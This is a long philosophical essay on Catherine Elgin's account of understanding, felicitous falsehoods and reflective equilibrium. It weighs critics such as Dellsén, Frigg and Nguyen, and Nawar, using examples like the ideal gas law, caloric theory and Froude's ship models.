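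This rules out numbers that are right only by luck as a source of understanding, but it doesn't rule out pointless questions. Someone might ask only about features that a favourite model happens to get right. Because the threshold depends on the question, it can't be used to show that the question was a bad one. Elgin has to base that criticism on the standards that inquirers set for one another.

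## What keeps the standard from being arbitrary

Almost anyone can find a purpose that their favourite model serves, so Elgin needs a check on purposes as well as on models. Her check comes from the idea that people accept a model only as part of an account, which she describes, in a passage De Regt quotes, as "a constellation of mutually supportive commitments that bear on a topic". An account also includes methods, standards and goals. For example, the account that contains the ideal gas law also covers how to read a pressure gauge, what molecules are, and the pressures at which people shouldn't rely on the law.

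Elgin considers an account acceptable if it is in reflective equilibrium, which requires that its parts support one another and that the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. To give people understanding, it must also be responsive to evidence and "grounded in fact". In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun trace the idea of equilibrium to Goodman, who used it to justify rules of logic, and to Rawls, who used it in ethics. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. She can qualify the rule or change her mind about the case, and she keeps adjusting until her rules and judgements agree. Elgin applies this procedure to everything people accept when they are trying to understand something.

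### The stolen Latin book

Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, uses a story about a theft at a school to explain how claims can support one another, and she tells it again in *True Enough*. Somebody has stolen Meg's Latin book from her locker, and there are three unreliable witnesses. Anne proves theorems in her head and barely notices what happens around her, Ben forgets to wear his glasses, and Chauncy is a liar. All three say that the thief had spiked green hair. They belong to different circles and don't speak to one another, so they probably did not make up the story together, and green hair is not part of anyone's stereotype of a textbook thief. The best explanation of their agreement is that the thief did have spiked green hair.

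Elgin gives no figures, but invented ones illustrate the effect. Suppose that one textbook thief in a thousand has green hair, and that each witness has a 30 per cent chance of reporting green hair if the thief has it and a 1 per cent chance if he does not. One report raises the probability that the thief had green hair from 0.1 to about 3 per cent, two raise it to about 47 per cent, and three to about 96 per cent. The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. If they had agreed on a story beforehand, three reports would be no stronger evidence than one.

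Other people at the school contradict the story. Mrs Abercrombie, the geometry teacher, saw a young man in a green hat. Ms Mintz, the hall monitor, says the corridor was empty, and Mr Miller, who teaches classics, says that students do not want Latin books enough to steal them. Elgin looks for reasons to discount or reinterpret each of these reports rather than letting the majority overrule them. Mrs Abercrombie is short-sighted and can't imagine that anyone has green hair, so her report of a green hat supports the story. Ms Mintz sometimes slips out for a cigarette, and the three witnesses saw one another in the corridor. Mr Miller has a good point, but the book was in the locker in the morning and is now gone.

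Elgin argues that coherence supports an account only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the account is at least roughly true. This is her answer to the objection that a good novel is more coherent than a scientific account, since the best explanation of *Middlemarch*'s coherence is George Eliot's skill as a novelist.

Van Cleve (2005), in *Why Coherence Is Not Enough*, objects that agreement can't create credibility from nothing, and that the reports need more initial credibility than views like Elgin's allow. The invented figures support the first half of his objection. If each witness were equally likely to report green hair whether or not the thief had it, any number of reports would leave the probability at 0.1 per cent. Elgin does give the reports some weight, because she holds that whatever seems true to people has a slight, easily lost claim to their acceptance. In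 her reply, *Weaving the Web of Belief*, she points to a proof that enough independent witnesses can make a claim highly probable even if each is only slightly credible. She concedes that the proof covers only witnesses who agree on a single claim, whereas the parts of an account support one another more loosely. So the story shows that weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but nobody has shown in general how much an account gains when its parts support one another.

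Her reply also covers people who deceive themselves. A father believes his daughter gets bad marks because her teachers miss her quirky brilliance. He ignores her unfinished homework, although he would count it against any other child. His beliefs about her fit together only because he breaks his own rules for judging students. Someone who defends a pet model by choosing a convenient question is in the same position if she would not accept that defence of anyone else's model.

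### How evidence can overturn an account

In Elgin's account of coherence, one observation can defeat a large theory, despite the theory's many claims, because people have learned to trust observations. What people see usually fits with what they see next and with what others report, while premonitions usually don't fit with anything. People also learn when observations are unreliable, as when someone finds out that she is colour-blind and stops relying on her eyes to tell red from green. Scientists likewise trust a radio telescope because they understand what it detects and how. An observation that overturns a theory therefore always depends on reasons for trusting observations of that kind.

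Accounts that contain falsehoods are open to evidence in the same way. Suppose a chemist seals a gas in a flask at 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals and warms it to 330 kelvin. She accepts the ideal gas law as accurate to within 1 per cent under these conditions, so she expects about 110 kilopascals. If the gauge shows 104, something in her account is wrong. She will suspect a leak first, then the gauge, and the law only if both are in order. The law is false, but it led her to expect a definite result, and she has to give up some part of her account when the result is different.

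This freedom to choose what to give up does not protect every theory. Elgin borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson in which physicists used it to save Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. In a flowing liquid, molecules constantly drift in and out of any small region, so no particle keeps the same parts long enough for physicists to apply the law to it. They kept the law and changed what they count as a particle, letting the molecules come and go as long as the average mass stays the same. The change was reasonable because it let them predict flows. Elgin rejects astrology, even though its claims support one another, because its predictions are either too vague to test or wrong.

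Coherence can also justify accepting something before there is evidence for it. Elgin's example is the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, which physicists accepted for reasons of symmetry. She mistakenly wrote in 2005 that there is no direct evidence of positrons. Carl Anderson photographed their tracks in 1932, and hospitals use them for scans. The example works better if it is limited to the period before those photographs. Paul Dirac predicted the particle in 1931 because his equations implied it, and Anderson's photographs then gave physicists direct evidence.

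### The Central Park Five

The philosopher Lisa Warenski thinks these constraints are too weak, because an account can be coherent to the people who accept it and still be false and racist. In April 1989 somebody raped and nearly killed a woman who was jogging in New York's Central Park. The police arrested five Black and Latino teenagers, who confessed under pressure, and juries convicted them in 1990. In 2002 another man, Matias Reyes, confessed, his DNA matched, and a judge threw out the convictions. Warenski argues that the newspapers' first version of the story was coherent, at least to white New Yorkers, because it agreed with what many of them already believed about young Black men.

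Elgin replies that the case against the five was not coherent. They had confessed under duress, their confessions contradicted one another, and they could not have got from where they had supposedly robbed male joggers to where the woman was attacked in the time available. Jurors could have seen that the story did not fit together without knowing which parts were true. Newspaper readers had less information, so for them she relies on her other requirement, that an acceptable account be at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Believing that a story is coherent doesn't make it so. White New Yorkers had lived through the civil rights movement, could have listened to Black New Yorkers, and knew better than to jump to conclusions.

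This answers the actual case well. A harder case would be a frame-up so careful that the confessions agreed, the times fitted and nobody had evidence of anything else. An account that blamed the wrong people might then meet both requirements. Elgin could call the jurors blameless, as most veritists would, but a veritist can also say that the verdict failed because the defendants were innocent. Elgin insists that it matters whether they were guilty, and she needs the requirement that an account be grounded in fact to explain why this should matter to someone who only wants to understand what happened.

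### Rivals and their probabilities

Finnur Dellsén points out that a long account can be unlikely to be entirely true even when each of its claims is very likely. If an account consists of 100 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. With 500 such claims it is less than 1 per cent. An investigator who could accept only what is probably true would have to accept less and less as her account grew, although her understanding seems to improve. Dellsén's *Rational Understanding* concludes that an account can be acceptable however improbable it is. As Elgin summarises his proposal, an account is acceptable if it is significantly more probable than any other that answers exactly the same questions. *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (Dellsén 2024) presents a later version as a theory of what reflective equilibrium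 is. An agent reaches it by accepting exactly what follows from the most probable comprehensive theory.

Elgin calls Dellsén's idea terrific and close to her own, but they disagree about cases where two accounts are equally good. She allows people to accept either account, as physicists might have accepted the wave theory or the particle theory of light, as long as they don't combine them. On Dellsén's model, neither would be acceptable. Elgin also suggests a minimum standard, because the oracle at Delphi would not have given anyone an understanding of the future just by doing better than other oracles.

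Neither of them mentions a further problem with idealised models. Physicists know that the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation are both false of real gases. Taken literally, each has a probability of practically zero, so comparing probabilities doesn't help a physicist choose between them. Dellsén could instead compare claims about the models, such as "the ideal gas law is accurate to 1 per cent in this flask", which may be very probable. He would then be using his model to test claims about how far a model can be trusted, and somebody would still have to decide how much accuracy is enough.

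Potochnik raises a related difficulty for Elgin's own view. Scientists use models that contradict one another, such as a gas whose molecules attract each other and one whose molecules do not. If an account has to be consistent, it seems they cannot accept both, especially since Elgin required in 2005 that even a person's views on unrelated subjects "can be conjoined without contradiction". In her later replies she relies on the limits that come with accepting a model, as she does for the two models of the nucleus. The requirement of consistency can then apply to the models together with their limits. An instruction to ignore the attraction below one bar does not contradict an instruction to allow for it at fifty bar.

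### Standards that a community sets

A person could still meet all these requirements by adopting lax standards. Elgin's safeguard is that standards belong to communities of inquirers. She bases it on Immanuel Kant's view that people should act only on principles they could lay down as lawmakers in a community of free and equal persons. Under her "epistemic imperative", people should accept only what they could defend as lawmakers in a community of inquirers. Colombo explains that members of such a community improve their account by rejecting, correcting and adding to what they accept, and that they judge the improvement by their current standards.

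Suppose a researcher tests twenty useless drugs and counts a result as a success if chance alone would produce it one time in twenty. She has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. If she publishes only that result, she is relying on a rule that she could not recommend to her colleagues, because she needs to trust their results. Elgin therefore regards fraud and selective reporting as failures by science's own standards as well as moral failures. Colombo replies that part of the remedy has to be structural, because journals and universities reward such behaviour. He thinks Elgin could have given these institutions more attention.

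The imperative also rules out trusting the ideal gas law because it gives the right pressure for carbon dioxide near 600 bar. Someone who trusted it for that reason would have to defend the rule that a model is acceptable if it gives the right answer to at least one question. Nearly every model passes that test, including the flat Earth, so the rule is useless to inquirers who depend on one another's models.

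Members of a community don't have to agree. Elgin describes two people who disagree, with equally good reasons, about whether Neanderthals buried their dead. Both may keep their views if the community judges that this serves its aims better, for example because one of them may eventually find decisive evidence. But she denies that the standards are good only because they lead to success. She thinks that even if a demon made every method fail, people should prefer careful inquiry to jumping to conclusions, and Newton would still deserve admiration.

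If communities make their own rules, the rules of astrologers may seem as good as those of astronomers. De Regt reports that Elgin denies this, saying that outsiders can judge a community's claims and methods by "coarse-grained measures that apply across realms". He considers her discussion too brief and thinks she should have engaged with the literature on relativism. The 2005 chapter supplies some candidates for such measures. Accounts have to be consistent, people have to treat like cases alike or give a reason for not doing so, and those who make claims about observable events have to accept the results of observation. The last requirement applies to astrologers, because they make predictions about people's lives, but mathematicians have a good reason for not testing infinite sets in a laboratory.

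Elgin is also not a relativist about truth. In her replies she holds that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, whatever any community thinks. The accounts people are entitled to accept do vary, but they vary on most theories of justification, because people have different evidence. De Regt's complaint is still fair in one respect. A community could satisfy these coarse measures while sharing standards that direct all its members away from important evidence. Elgin can criticise such a community if its members suppress objections, since, as De Regt notes, she requires "uncoerced conversation". If they are open-minded and merely unlucky, the only objection to their account is that it conflicts with the facts.

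### What "grounded in fact" adds

De Regt's more serious complaint, about truth, is that Elgin requires understanding to answer to the facts but judges claims by their place in an equilibrium. Baumberger and Brun find the same ambiguity in two descriptions of understanding in *True Enough*. Early in the book, Elgin says that understanding a topic consists in accepting a system of commitments in reflective equilibrium. Later she describes it as a commitment to a body of information that is, among other things, grounded in fact.

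In *Considered Judgment*, Elgin tied an account to what people already had some reason to accept before they began to revise it. But those starting points are also commitments, and people can be wrong about all of them. In *True Enough* she adds that there must be "a tether that connects the system to the facts it pertains to". The tether is exemplification, so an account containing the ideal gas law is tied to the helium in a balloon by a pattern that the law and the helium share. Whether they share it depends on the helium, no matter how reasonable it was to think they did.

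Baumberger and Brun argue that Elgin should therefore keep the link to the facts as a separate condition. They compare two sixteenth-century astronomers, a follower of Copernicus and a follower of Ptolemy, whose accounts are equally well balanced and equally skillfully used. The Copernican understands the motions of the planets better, and only the facts can explain why. But Copernicus was also wrong about a lot. Elgin points out in another context that he thought the Earth's orbit was circular. Baumberger and Brun therefore treat the link to the facts as a measure of how good someone's understanding is, not as a pass-or-fail test.

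On this view, reflective equilibrium is related to being true enough as justification is related to truth. It gives people good reasons to think their account answers to the facts, but it can't guarantee that it does. The proposal clarifies Elgin's position and requires little change to it, since she already accepts that people can be reasonable and wrong. It fits less well with her claim that no standard from outside inquiry justifies the standards inquirers use. She could hold both if the facts determine how well people understand and the community's standards determine what they may accept. When she explains in her reply why the theory of evolution gives people an understanding of the diversity of life, she lists being grounded in fact alongside reflective equilibrium, which suggests that she means grounding in fact as a further requirement.

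They also want a condition on the person, since someone can own a shelf of books on evolution without understanding it. They think she must be able to draw conclusions from the theory, in typical cases to explain things with it, and perhaps to judge where it stops applying. Elgin agrees that understanding requires something of the person, and her notion of acceptance already includes the ability to use what one accepts. But she disagrees about the need to explain. A student may be able to show why Mercury sometimes seems to move backwards by turning the handle of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, without being able to put the reason into words. If she can also show what would happen if Mercury were a little further from the sun, Elgin sees no reason to deny that she understands.

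Baumberger and Brun also disagree with Elgin about how much people may change their views on the way to equilibrium. They worry that somebody could reach equilibrium by changing the subject. If a theory approved of racist discrimination, for example, people would conclude that it was not a moral theory at all. They therefore want inquirers to be able to explain each change they make to their earlier views. Elgin replies that people regularly change the subject with good reason. Somebody who begins with the rule that it is wrong to inflict pain on people for no reason may notice that the rule depends on pain, not on being human, and extend it to animals. Her example is convincing, but it meets Baumberger and Brun's condition, because the person can explain the change.

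### *Epistemic Ecology*

*True Enough* mainly compares an account with its available rivals. In her latest book, *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin also tests an account by what people can do with it next, including whether they can use it to find their own mistakes. She treats people as agents who adapt to their social and natural surroundings and change them in turn. In her view, a commitment is acceptable largely because it provides resources for further progress, and the positions people accept are "springboards for improvement rather than windows into the world".

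The book also gives communities a larger role. The MIT Press Podcast's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology" (MIT Press, 2025)* (2026) summarises her model this way: people learn to rely on shared standards to correct themselves, then contribute to those standards. Thinking for oneself and depending on others therefore strengthen each other. Responsible disagreement is useful because it can reveal what is wrong with the accepted view.

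Elgin's standard is harder to satisfy by choosing a convenient purpose because an account must also give people something new to work with. A flat-Earther who retreats to the claim that a building site is flat doesn't do that. But people usually find out only afterwards which accounts were good starting points for further inquiry, and some false theories were very good ones.

### Caloric

Caloric theory is a hard test, because it served its users well for decades. In the late eighteenth century most chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones and which nobody can create or destroy. Suppose a chemist drops a kilogram of copper at 100 degrees Celsius into a kilogram of water at 20 degrees. Copper needs only about 0.092 times as much caloric as water to warm by one degree. If the copper loses as much caloric as the water gains, both end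 up at

(0.092 × 100 + 1 × 20) / 1.092 ≈ 26.7 degrees

which is correct. Pierre-Simon Laplace also used caloric to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton's method gives about 290 metres per second at 20 degrees. Laplace allowed for the warming of air when sound compresses it, which he explained by caloric, and his method gives about 343, the right figure.

The caloric theory was wrong about friction. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, had horses turn a blunt drill against a cannon barrel under water, and after two and a half hours the water boiled. The barrel kept giving off heat as long as the horses walked, which is hard to explain if it held a fixed amount of fluid. Defenders of caloric suggested that drilling squeezed it out of the metal, although Rumford had found that the metal chips took as much heat to warm as ordinary metal. Most physicists kept the theory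 until James Joule measured how much work produces a given amount of heat. The results he reported in 1850, from paddles turning in water, paddles turning in mercury and pieces of iron rubbing together, agreed to within half a per cent. As with the three students at the school, there was no common source of error that would explain the agreement.

Elgin's requirements explain why physicists were right to give up caloric. By the 1850s, they had the theory that heat is a form of energy, which accounted for the copper and the water as well as the cannon. Caloric theory conflicted with Joule's measurements, so it was no longer as reasonable as its rival. The requirements also explain why physicists did not have to give it up in 1798, when no developed alternative handled mixtures and sound as well as caloric theory did.

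Elgin's account does not imply that the early believers were unreasonable. In 1783 Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier described both the fluid theory and the view that heat is a motion of particles, and declined to choose between them because their experiments on mixing fitted both. Elgin would have allowed chemists to accept either theory, whereas Dellsén's rule would have allowed neither.

Caloric does even better on the test in *Epistemic Ecology*. In 1824 Sadi Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that drives an engine by falling from hot to cold, as water drives a mill. From this he worked out that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, which physicists still accept. But he also assumed that all the heat leaving the boiler reaches the cold end. In an ideal engine working between 400 and 300 kelvin, only 750 of every 1,000 joules reach it, and the other 250 become work.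 Rudolf Clausius corrected this in 1850 and kept the rest. Caloric was an excellent springboard, so being a springboard can't be enough for an account to give people understanding of its subject.

Elgin has to rely on the facts here. In her replies she says that a person can grasp a caloric explanation of how heat moves without understanding how heat moves, because the content has to "link up to the phenomena". This requirement explains what Lavoisier lacked, but it is too harsh as a yes-or-no test. He could calculate the temperature of a mixture correctly, and the pattern he relied on is real whenever no work is done, since the copper does lose as much heat as the water gains. Baumberger and Brun's idea of better and worse understanding fits his case better, because he understood mixing fairly well, friction badly, and the nature of heat hardly at all.

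Engineers still calculate the temperatures of mixtures as if heat were a conserved fluid, and for them the fluid is a felicitous falsehood. They use the same arithmetic as Lavoisier, but they don't believe in the fluid, and they know that the calculation fails when something rubs, stirs or drives a piston. Lavoisier could not have identified that limit correctly, because nobody had yet measured the effects of friction.

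## Whether models are true when read non-literally

An engineer who calculates with the fluid theory of heat could say she believes only that, in an insulated vessel where nothing rubs, stirs or drives a piston, the hot body loses as much heat as the cold one gains. That belief is true. Frigg and Nguyen think something similar holds for scientific models in general, and that Elgin therefore had no need to give up the link between truth and acceptability.

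### Three claims that cannot all be true

They present the problem as a paradox made up of three claims, each of them plausible:

- Truth is necessary for epistemic acceptability (veritism).
- The claims of science have to be taken literally (literalism).
- Much of what science produces is literally false and yet acceptable.

"Acceptable" has Elgin's sense here. Both sides keep the last claim, since neither thinks idealisations are temporary. Elgin gives up veritism, and Frigg and Nguyen give up literalism. Someone could also give up both, but Frigg and Nguyen know of nobody who does.

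Literalism about models is the view that a model must share a feature with its target to represent that feature accurately. The population in the Hardy–Weinberg model is infinite, so on this view the model misrepresents the size of every real herd. Frigg and Nguyen reply that biologists who use the model do not ascribe an infinite size to the herd.

### Keys

Their account of what biologists do instead is called DEKI, after its four conditions. Something becomes a model when people interpret it as a thing of a certain kind. The model represents a target if it also meets these conditions:

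- **Denotation.** The model denotes the target.
- **Exemplification.** The model exemplifies certain features, under its interpretation.
- **Keying-up.** The model comes with a key, a rule that turns those features into others, which may be quite different.
- **Imputation.** The model's users ascribe at least one of the resulting features to the target.

Three of these four conditions are Elgin's, and the fourth, the key, replaces her phrase "or related ones". Accuracy is not one of the conditions. Sartori (2026), who defends and extends DEKI in *Representation and Artefactualism*, counts a model as accurate if the target has the features that the model's users impute to it.

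A map's scale is a familiar key. On a map that Frigg and Nguyen describe, Chicago and London are 40 centimetres apart, but nobody would call the map false for that reason. Sometimes the key leaves a feature unchanged. Watson and Crick's metal model of DNA was a double helix, and biologists ascribe that same shape to the molecule. A literal reading is then one on which the key leaves every feature unchanged.

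Their other everyday example is a car's wing mirror. It is convex, which gives the driver a wider view but makes everything in it look smaller and therefore further away. If the mirror has a radius of curvature of 1.4 metres and is one metre from the driver's eye, a car 20 metres behind it looks as small as a car about 50 metres away would look in a flat mirror. A driver who read the mirror as if it were flat might pull out into the other car's path, so manufacturers often engrave it with the words "objects in mirror are closer than they appear". Frigg and Nguyen count this warning as a key, and argue that for a driver who understands it, the image is an accurate representation of the road and no longer a felicitous falsehood. Models rarely carry such warnings, but students learn the keys by working with the models. Nobody who understands mechanics thinks that a physicist who models the sun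 as a point is claiming that it is that small.

The warning is a rather poor key, because it gives the direction of the correction but not its size. Drivers learn the size by practice, and few could state it. Frigg and Nguyen objected to the vagueness of "or related ones" and asked for keys that specify the connection explicitly, so it is awkward that the warning, one of their main examples, doesn't specify it.

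### A model ship

Shipbuilders have a much more exact key. Nguyen and Frigg imagine an engineer who has to find out how powerful an engine an ocean liner needs. She tows a scale model through a tank and measures the water's resistance. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude worked out how to get from the model's resistance to the ship's. He divided the total into friction and the resistance a hull meets because it makes waves. By dragging planks through a tank in Torquay, he found a formula for friction:

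R = f S V^1.825

S is the area of the hull under water, V is the speed, and f is a coefficient that depends on the hull's roughness and length. The engineer calculates the model's friction from this formula and subtracts it from the measured total to get the wave resistance.

To use that figure, she has to compare the model and the ship at the right speeds. Froude noticed that they make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are in the ratio of the square roots of their lengths. If the model's scale is 1:25, the ship has to move five times as fast as the model. At matching speeds, wave resistance is proportional to the amount of water the hull displaces, so the ship's wave resistance is 25 × 25 × 25, or 15,625, times the model's.

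Friction grows by a different factor. The ship's wetted area is 625 times the model's, and moving five times as fast multiplies friction by another 18.9. The coefficient f is about 14 per cent lower for a 200-metre hull than for an 8-metre one. Together these make the ship's friction roughly 10,000 times the model's.

Suppose an 8-metre model meets a resistance of 65 newtons at two metres per second, and the formula attributes 45 of them to friction. The other 20 newtons correspond to 312,500 for the ship at ten metres per second, and adding about 450,000 for friction gives a total of roughly 760,000 newtons. If the engineer multiplied all 65 newtons by the scale of 25, she would get only 1,625. If she multiplied them by 25 cubed, or 15,625, her result would be a third too high and the owners would pay for too large an engine.

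No single number converts the model's resistance into the ship's, and the ship's friction is calculated from Froude's tests on planks, not from the model. The engineer never ascribes the model's resistance to the ship, so it would be odd to say that her model contains a falsehood about it. But Elgin's argument relies mainly on other kinds of models, such as those with infinite populations or molecules of no size. Frigg and Nguyen's reply succeeds only if there are keys for those too.

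### Translating "infinite population"

Frigg and Nguyen propose that a biologist who applies the Hardy–Weinberg model to a herd takes the herd only to be large enough for genetic drift to be negligible. She then expects the genotypes to occur in roughly the proportions the model gives. Likewise, physicists who use the Ising model, an infinite grid of tiny magnets, to study a real magnet take it only to be large enough for its edges not to matter.

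Nguyen and Frigg call a rule of this sort a limit key and explain when it is safe, using the stunt planner who models a car as a sphere in a vacuum. If the sphere's path approaches its vacuum path as air resistance shrinks to zero, the planner can use the vacuum path for a real car that meets little resistance. Mathematicians call such a limit regular. A limit is singular if the behaviour jumps at the limit itself. For example, if a function equals 1 everywhere except at zero, where it equals 2, its value at zero is no guide to its values nearby.

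The Hardy–Weinberg model involves both regular and singular limits. The limit is regular for predictions about the next generation, because the typical effect of chance shrinks smoothly towards zero as populations get larger. But these effects add up over time, so in a population of 5,000, a typical shift in allele frequency of half a percentage point in one generation grows to about five points over 100 generations. The limit is singular for predictions about whether variation lasts for ever, because only an infinite population never loses it to chance.

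"Large enough for drift to be negligible" is therefore an incomplete translation, because it leaves out the time span and the precision the biologist needs. Adding them gives her a claim that may be true. But she gets them from her question, so deciding what to write in the key means deciding how close is close enough. Elgin's standard of being true enough for a purpose therefore still helps determine which true claim the biologist ends up with.

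Nguyen and Frigg also concede that scientists can rarely prove that all the limits are regular. The planner can prove this for air resistance, but not for the shape of the car or the bumps in the road. There she relies on her experience of how objects behave and on the fact that such models usually work.

### Why Frigg and Nguyen would rather give up literalism

Frigg and Nguyen's main argument is that Elgin's own account allows models to be read non-literally. She says that a model's user imputes the features it exemplifies "or related ones", and in her example of the caricatured nose, the viewer imputes a related feature. But if users can do this, a model with an infinite population need not be false of a finite herd. Elgin's case against veritism requires such models to be false, and Frigg and Nguyen find no reason in her work to read them in the way that makes them false.

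Elgin accepts part of this. She says she should have written that models cannot plausibly be construed as *literally* true, and should have considered whether figurative truth could play the role she gives to felicitous falsehoods, though she doubts that it can.

Frigg and Nguyen give four reasons for preferring their solution, none of which they regard as decisive. One is that people read many representations non-literally. The Central line is red on the London Underground map, but passengers don't expect red trains, and a chemist who sees litmus paper turn red concludes that the solution is acidic, not that it is red. Another is that scientists read models the same way. Physicists apply a two-dimensional version of the Ising model to certain crystals without believing that the crystals are flat. They conclude that the forces within each layer are strong and those between layers are weak.

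Their third reason is that philosophers have framed their debates about confirmation, induction and scientific realism in terms of truth and belief, and Elgin's proposal would require them to start again. "Rebels need causes", they write, and Elgin has not shown that a revolution is necessary. But their own proposal would also require some revision, since by their account both realists and the best-known anti-realists assume that theories should be read literally. The revision is smaller, because the debate about how much to believe can go on as before, but about claims interpreted with a key.

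The last reason is that accounts of explanation already read models in a similar way. Strevens, for example, takes a parameter set to zero to mean that the factor makes no difference. Frigg and Nguyen treat this as one kind of key among many, since it doesn't fit maps or model ships. The parallel shows that others also read models non-literally, but Elgin could accept Strevens's reading of the zero and still call the model a falsehood.

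### Restating the gas law

Nawar defends veritism without relying on a theory of representation. He suggests hedging the ideal gas law with "approximately" or restating it as a true description of some gases under some conditions. Chemistry textbooks often present it as a limiting law, which gases obey more closely as their pressure approaches zero. Adding "approximately" does not help with the assumption that molecules have no size, so he would replace that assumption with the claim that their size is irrelevant under certain conditions.

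He also argues that such truths are always worth more than the falsehoods they replace. Someone who takes PV = nRT to be exact understands gases better once she learns the truth that it is only approximate. This seems undeniable, but the argument should compare her with Elgin's physicist rather than with her earlier self. Elgin holds that people should know whether they are accepting a claim as true or as a felicitous falsehood. Her physicist therefore knows that the gas law is an idealisation, and can also reason with the law without that qualification.

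Elgin's main reply is that the hedged law cannot support the same inferences as the unhedged one, but a veritist can improve it by adding figures. It is true, for example, that PV is within 1 per cent of nRT for carbon dioxide between 300 and 330 kelvin and below two bar. This implies that 0.4 moles in a ten-litre tank at 300 kelvin have a pressure between 98.8 and 100.8 kilopascals.

The difference appears when the physicist warms the tank to 330 kelvin. The plain law implies that the pressure rises by 10 per cent, which is close to the real rise of about 10.1 per cent. The restated law implies only that it rises by between 7.8 and 12.2 per cent, because it allows the error to be 1 per cent in one direction at the start and 1 per cent in the other at the end. The veritist can add a further truth about the errors, but she will have to do this again for other inferences.

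In other cases the restated law is the safer premise. When carbon dioxide at room temperature expands through a valve, it cools by about one degree for every bar of pressure it loses. PV = nRT and the laws of thermodynamics together wrongly imply that its temperature stays the same. The restated law, that PV is within 1 per cent of nRT, implies nothing about whether the gas cools, so someone who reasons from it avoids the mistake.

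Elgin is right that the restated law does not fully replace the plain law, because the plain law allows more inferences and often better ones. But some of those inferences are bad. To use the plain law well, a physicist has to know which inferences to trust, and that knowledge consists of truths like Nawar's.

### Falsehoods as instruments

Nawar's other proposal is for falsehoods that nobody can restate as truths. He argues that veritists, who object to believing falsehoods, need not object to using them. A chemist may assume that molecules are points to reach true beliefs about pressure, as long as she doesn't believe the assumption. Veritists can also treat some falsehoods as better than others. The Shard, a London skyscraper, is 310 metres high. Someone who thinks it is 305 metres high is wrong, but many truths follow from that belief, such as that the building is over 300 metres high.

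Elgin's answer, that a theory such as general relativity has more than instrumental value, concerns what makes understanding worth having. There is also a simpler problem, which is that in the paradox a claim is acceptable if people may reason with it for cognitive ends, as Nawar's chemist does with her assumption. A veritist who allows this has, like Elgin, given up the claim that truth is necessary for acceptability. That leaves Nawar's two theses, about the value of truth and the aim of belief. Elgin does not advise anybody to believe falsehoods either, so she and Nawar differ here only about value.

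### Combining truths and moving them

Elgin accepts that a sentence like "love is blind" can be true as a metaphor. But she wants to keep figurative truth apart from literal truth, which has logical advantages that people rely on. Any two literal truths can be joined by "and" to make a third, but figurative truths sometimes can't. A physicist may have reason to say that the nucleus is a liquid drop, and at other times that it is a rigid shell, but not that it is both.

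A literal truth stays true in a new setting. "It is raining" is true only at some times and places, but a speaker can specify the time and place. "It rains in Boston at noon on 4 May 2019" is true everywhere and always if it is true at all. Elgin says that figurative, approximate and partial truths, by contrast, tend to hold only for certain purposes.

The argument about "and" assumes that Frigg and Nguyen take "the nucleus is a liquid drop" to be figuratively true, but they don't need to. Suppose two cities are 40 centimetres apart on one map and 80 on another. "They are 40 centimetres apart and 80 centimetres apart" is a contradiction, but applying each map's scale gives 4,000 miles both times. Readers should combine the claims they get after using the key, and those are literal claims about the world. Elgin herself points out that a man can, without contradiction, be literally a human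 being and metaphorically a golden retriever, because of his indiscriminate enthusiasm.

Elgin's point about settings is harder to answer. "Drift is negligible in this herd" may be true for a biologist interested in the next generation and false for her colleague planning a century of conservation. The biologist can make a claim that holds in both settings by writing "chance will typically shift this allele by less than one percentage point in the next generation". So veritists can have literal truths with all the advantages Elgin describes, but only if they spell the claims out. In practice scientists usually leave them short, so what they write holds only in the limited range of settings Elgin describes.

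### Discoveries and novels

Elgin also doubts that a key can always guide people's use of a model, because models sometimes reveal things nobody expected. A key can handle many surprises. For example, a reader can use a map's scale to find the distance between two villages that no mapmaker thought of comparing. Cases are harder when scientists have no rule for interpreting the surprising feature. The equation for the electron that Paul Dirac published in 1928 had solutions with negative energy, and physicists did not know what in nature corresponded to them. In 1930 Dirac suggested that gaps among the negative-energy states were protons. Others objected that such a gap would need to have the electron's mass, and in 1931 he concluded that it was a new particle, the positron.

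Sartori treats keys as provisional and says that scientists revise them as they understand a model better. This describes Dirac's work well, but it supports Elgin on one point. Dirac worked out his key in response to a puzzling feature, so the key can't have drawn his attention to that feature. The skill of noticing that a feature might matter is therefore not part of any key.

If scientists can revise keys, somebody could choose a key just to make a bad model come out accurate, much as a believer in a flat Earth can choose a convenient purpose. Sartori answers that the key has to fit the assumptions used to build the model, and that the imputed claims need support from outside the model. Froude's key meets this standard because he tested it.

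Elgin's last objection is that if figurative truth counts, then *Pride and Prejudice*, the *Iliad* and even *Winnie-the-Pooh* are true. She is happy with this result but suspects that hard-nosed veritists will not be. Nguyen and Frigg apply their account to art. Philip Jackson's statue of Gandhi in London's Parliament Square has a lower plinth than the other statues there, which they read as imputing to Gandhi that he saw himself as a man of the people. A veritist can accept this, because it is an ordinary claim that historians can check, and she can treat *Pride and Prejudice* in the same way. She need only believe, for example, that first impressions often mislead, not that Elizabeth Bennet existed. But readers of novels, unlike shipbuilders, don't agree on a key, so it is often unclear which claim to check.

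### Tools, possibilities and the mind

Some philosophers see models as artefacts that scientists build and use as tools, and doubt that representation explains much about them. Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira argues that if a model can represent its target and still be wrong about it, representing the target does not explain why the model succeeds. Sartori replies that representation is only a precondition for success, which comes from accuracy, and that accuracy is not up to the user. Someone can declare a pencil to be a model of the universe, but the declaration doesn't make the model accurate.

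Another of these philosophers, Tarja Knuuttila, points to a model that the economist James Tobin published in 1970. Milton Friedman had argued that money drives the economy, partly on the grounds that the growth of the money supply peaks before income does. Tobin built a model in which money has no such influence and the peaks still come in that order. Knuuttila thinks the model has no real economy as its target. Sartori answers that a key can turn it into the claim that a real economy *could* work this way. That claim is very weak, and almost any consistent model would support one like it, but it was enough to answer an argument based only on timing.

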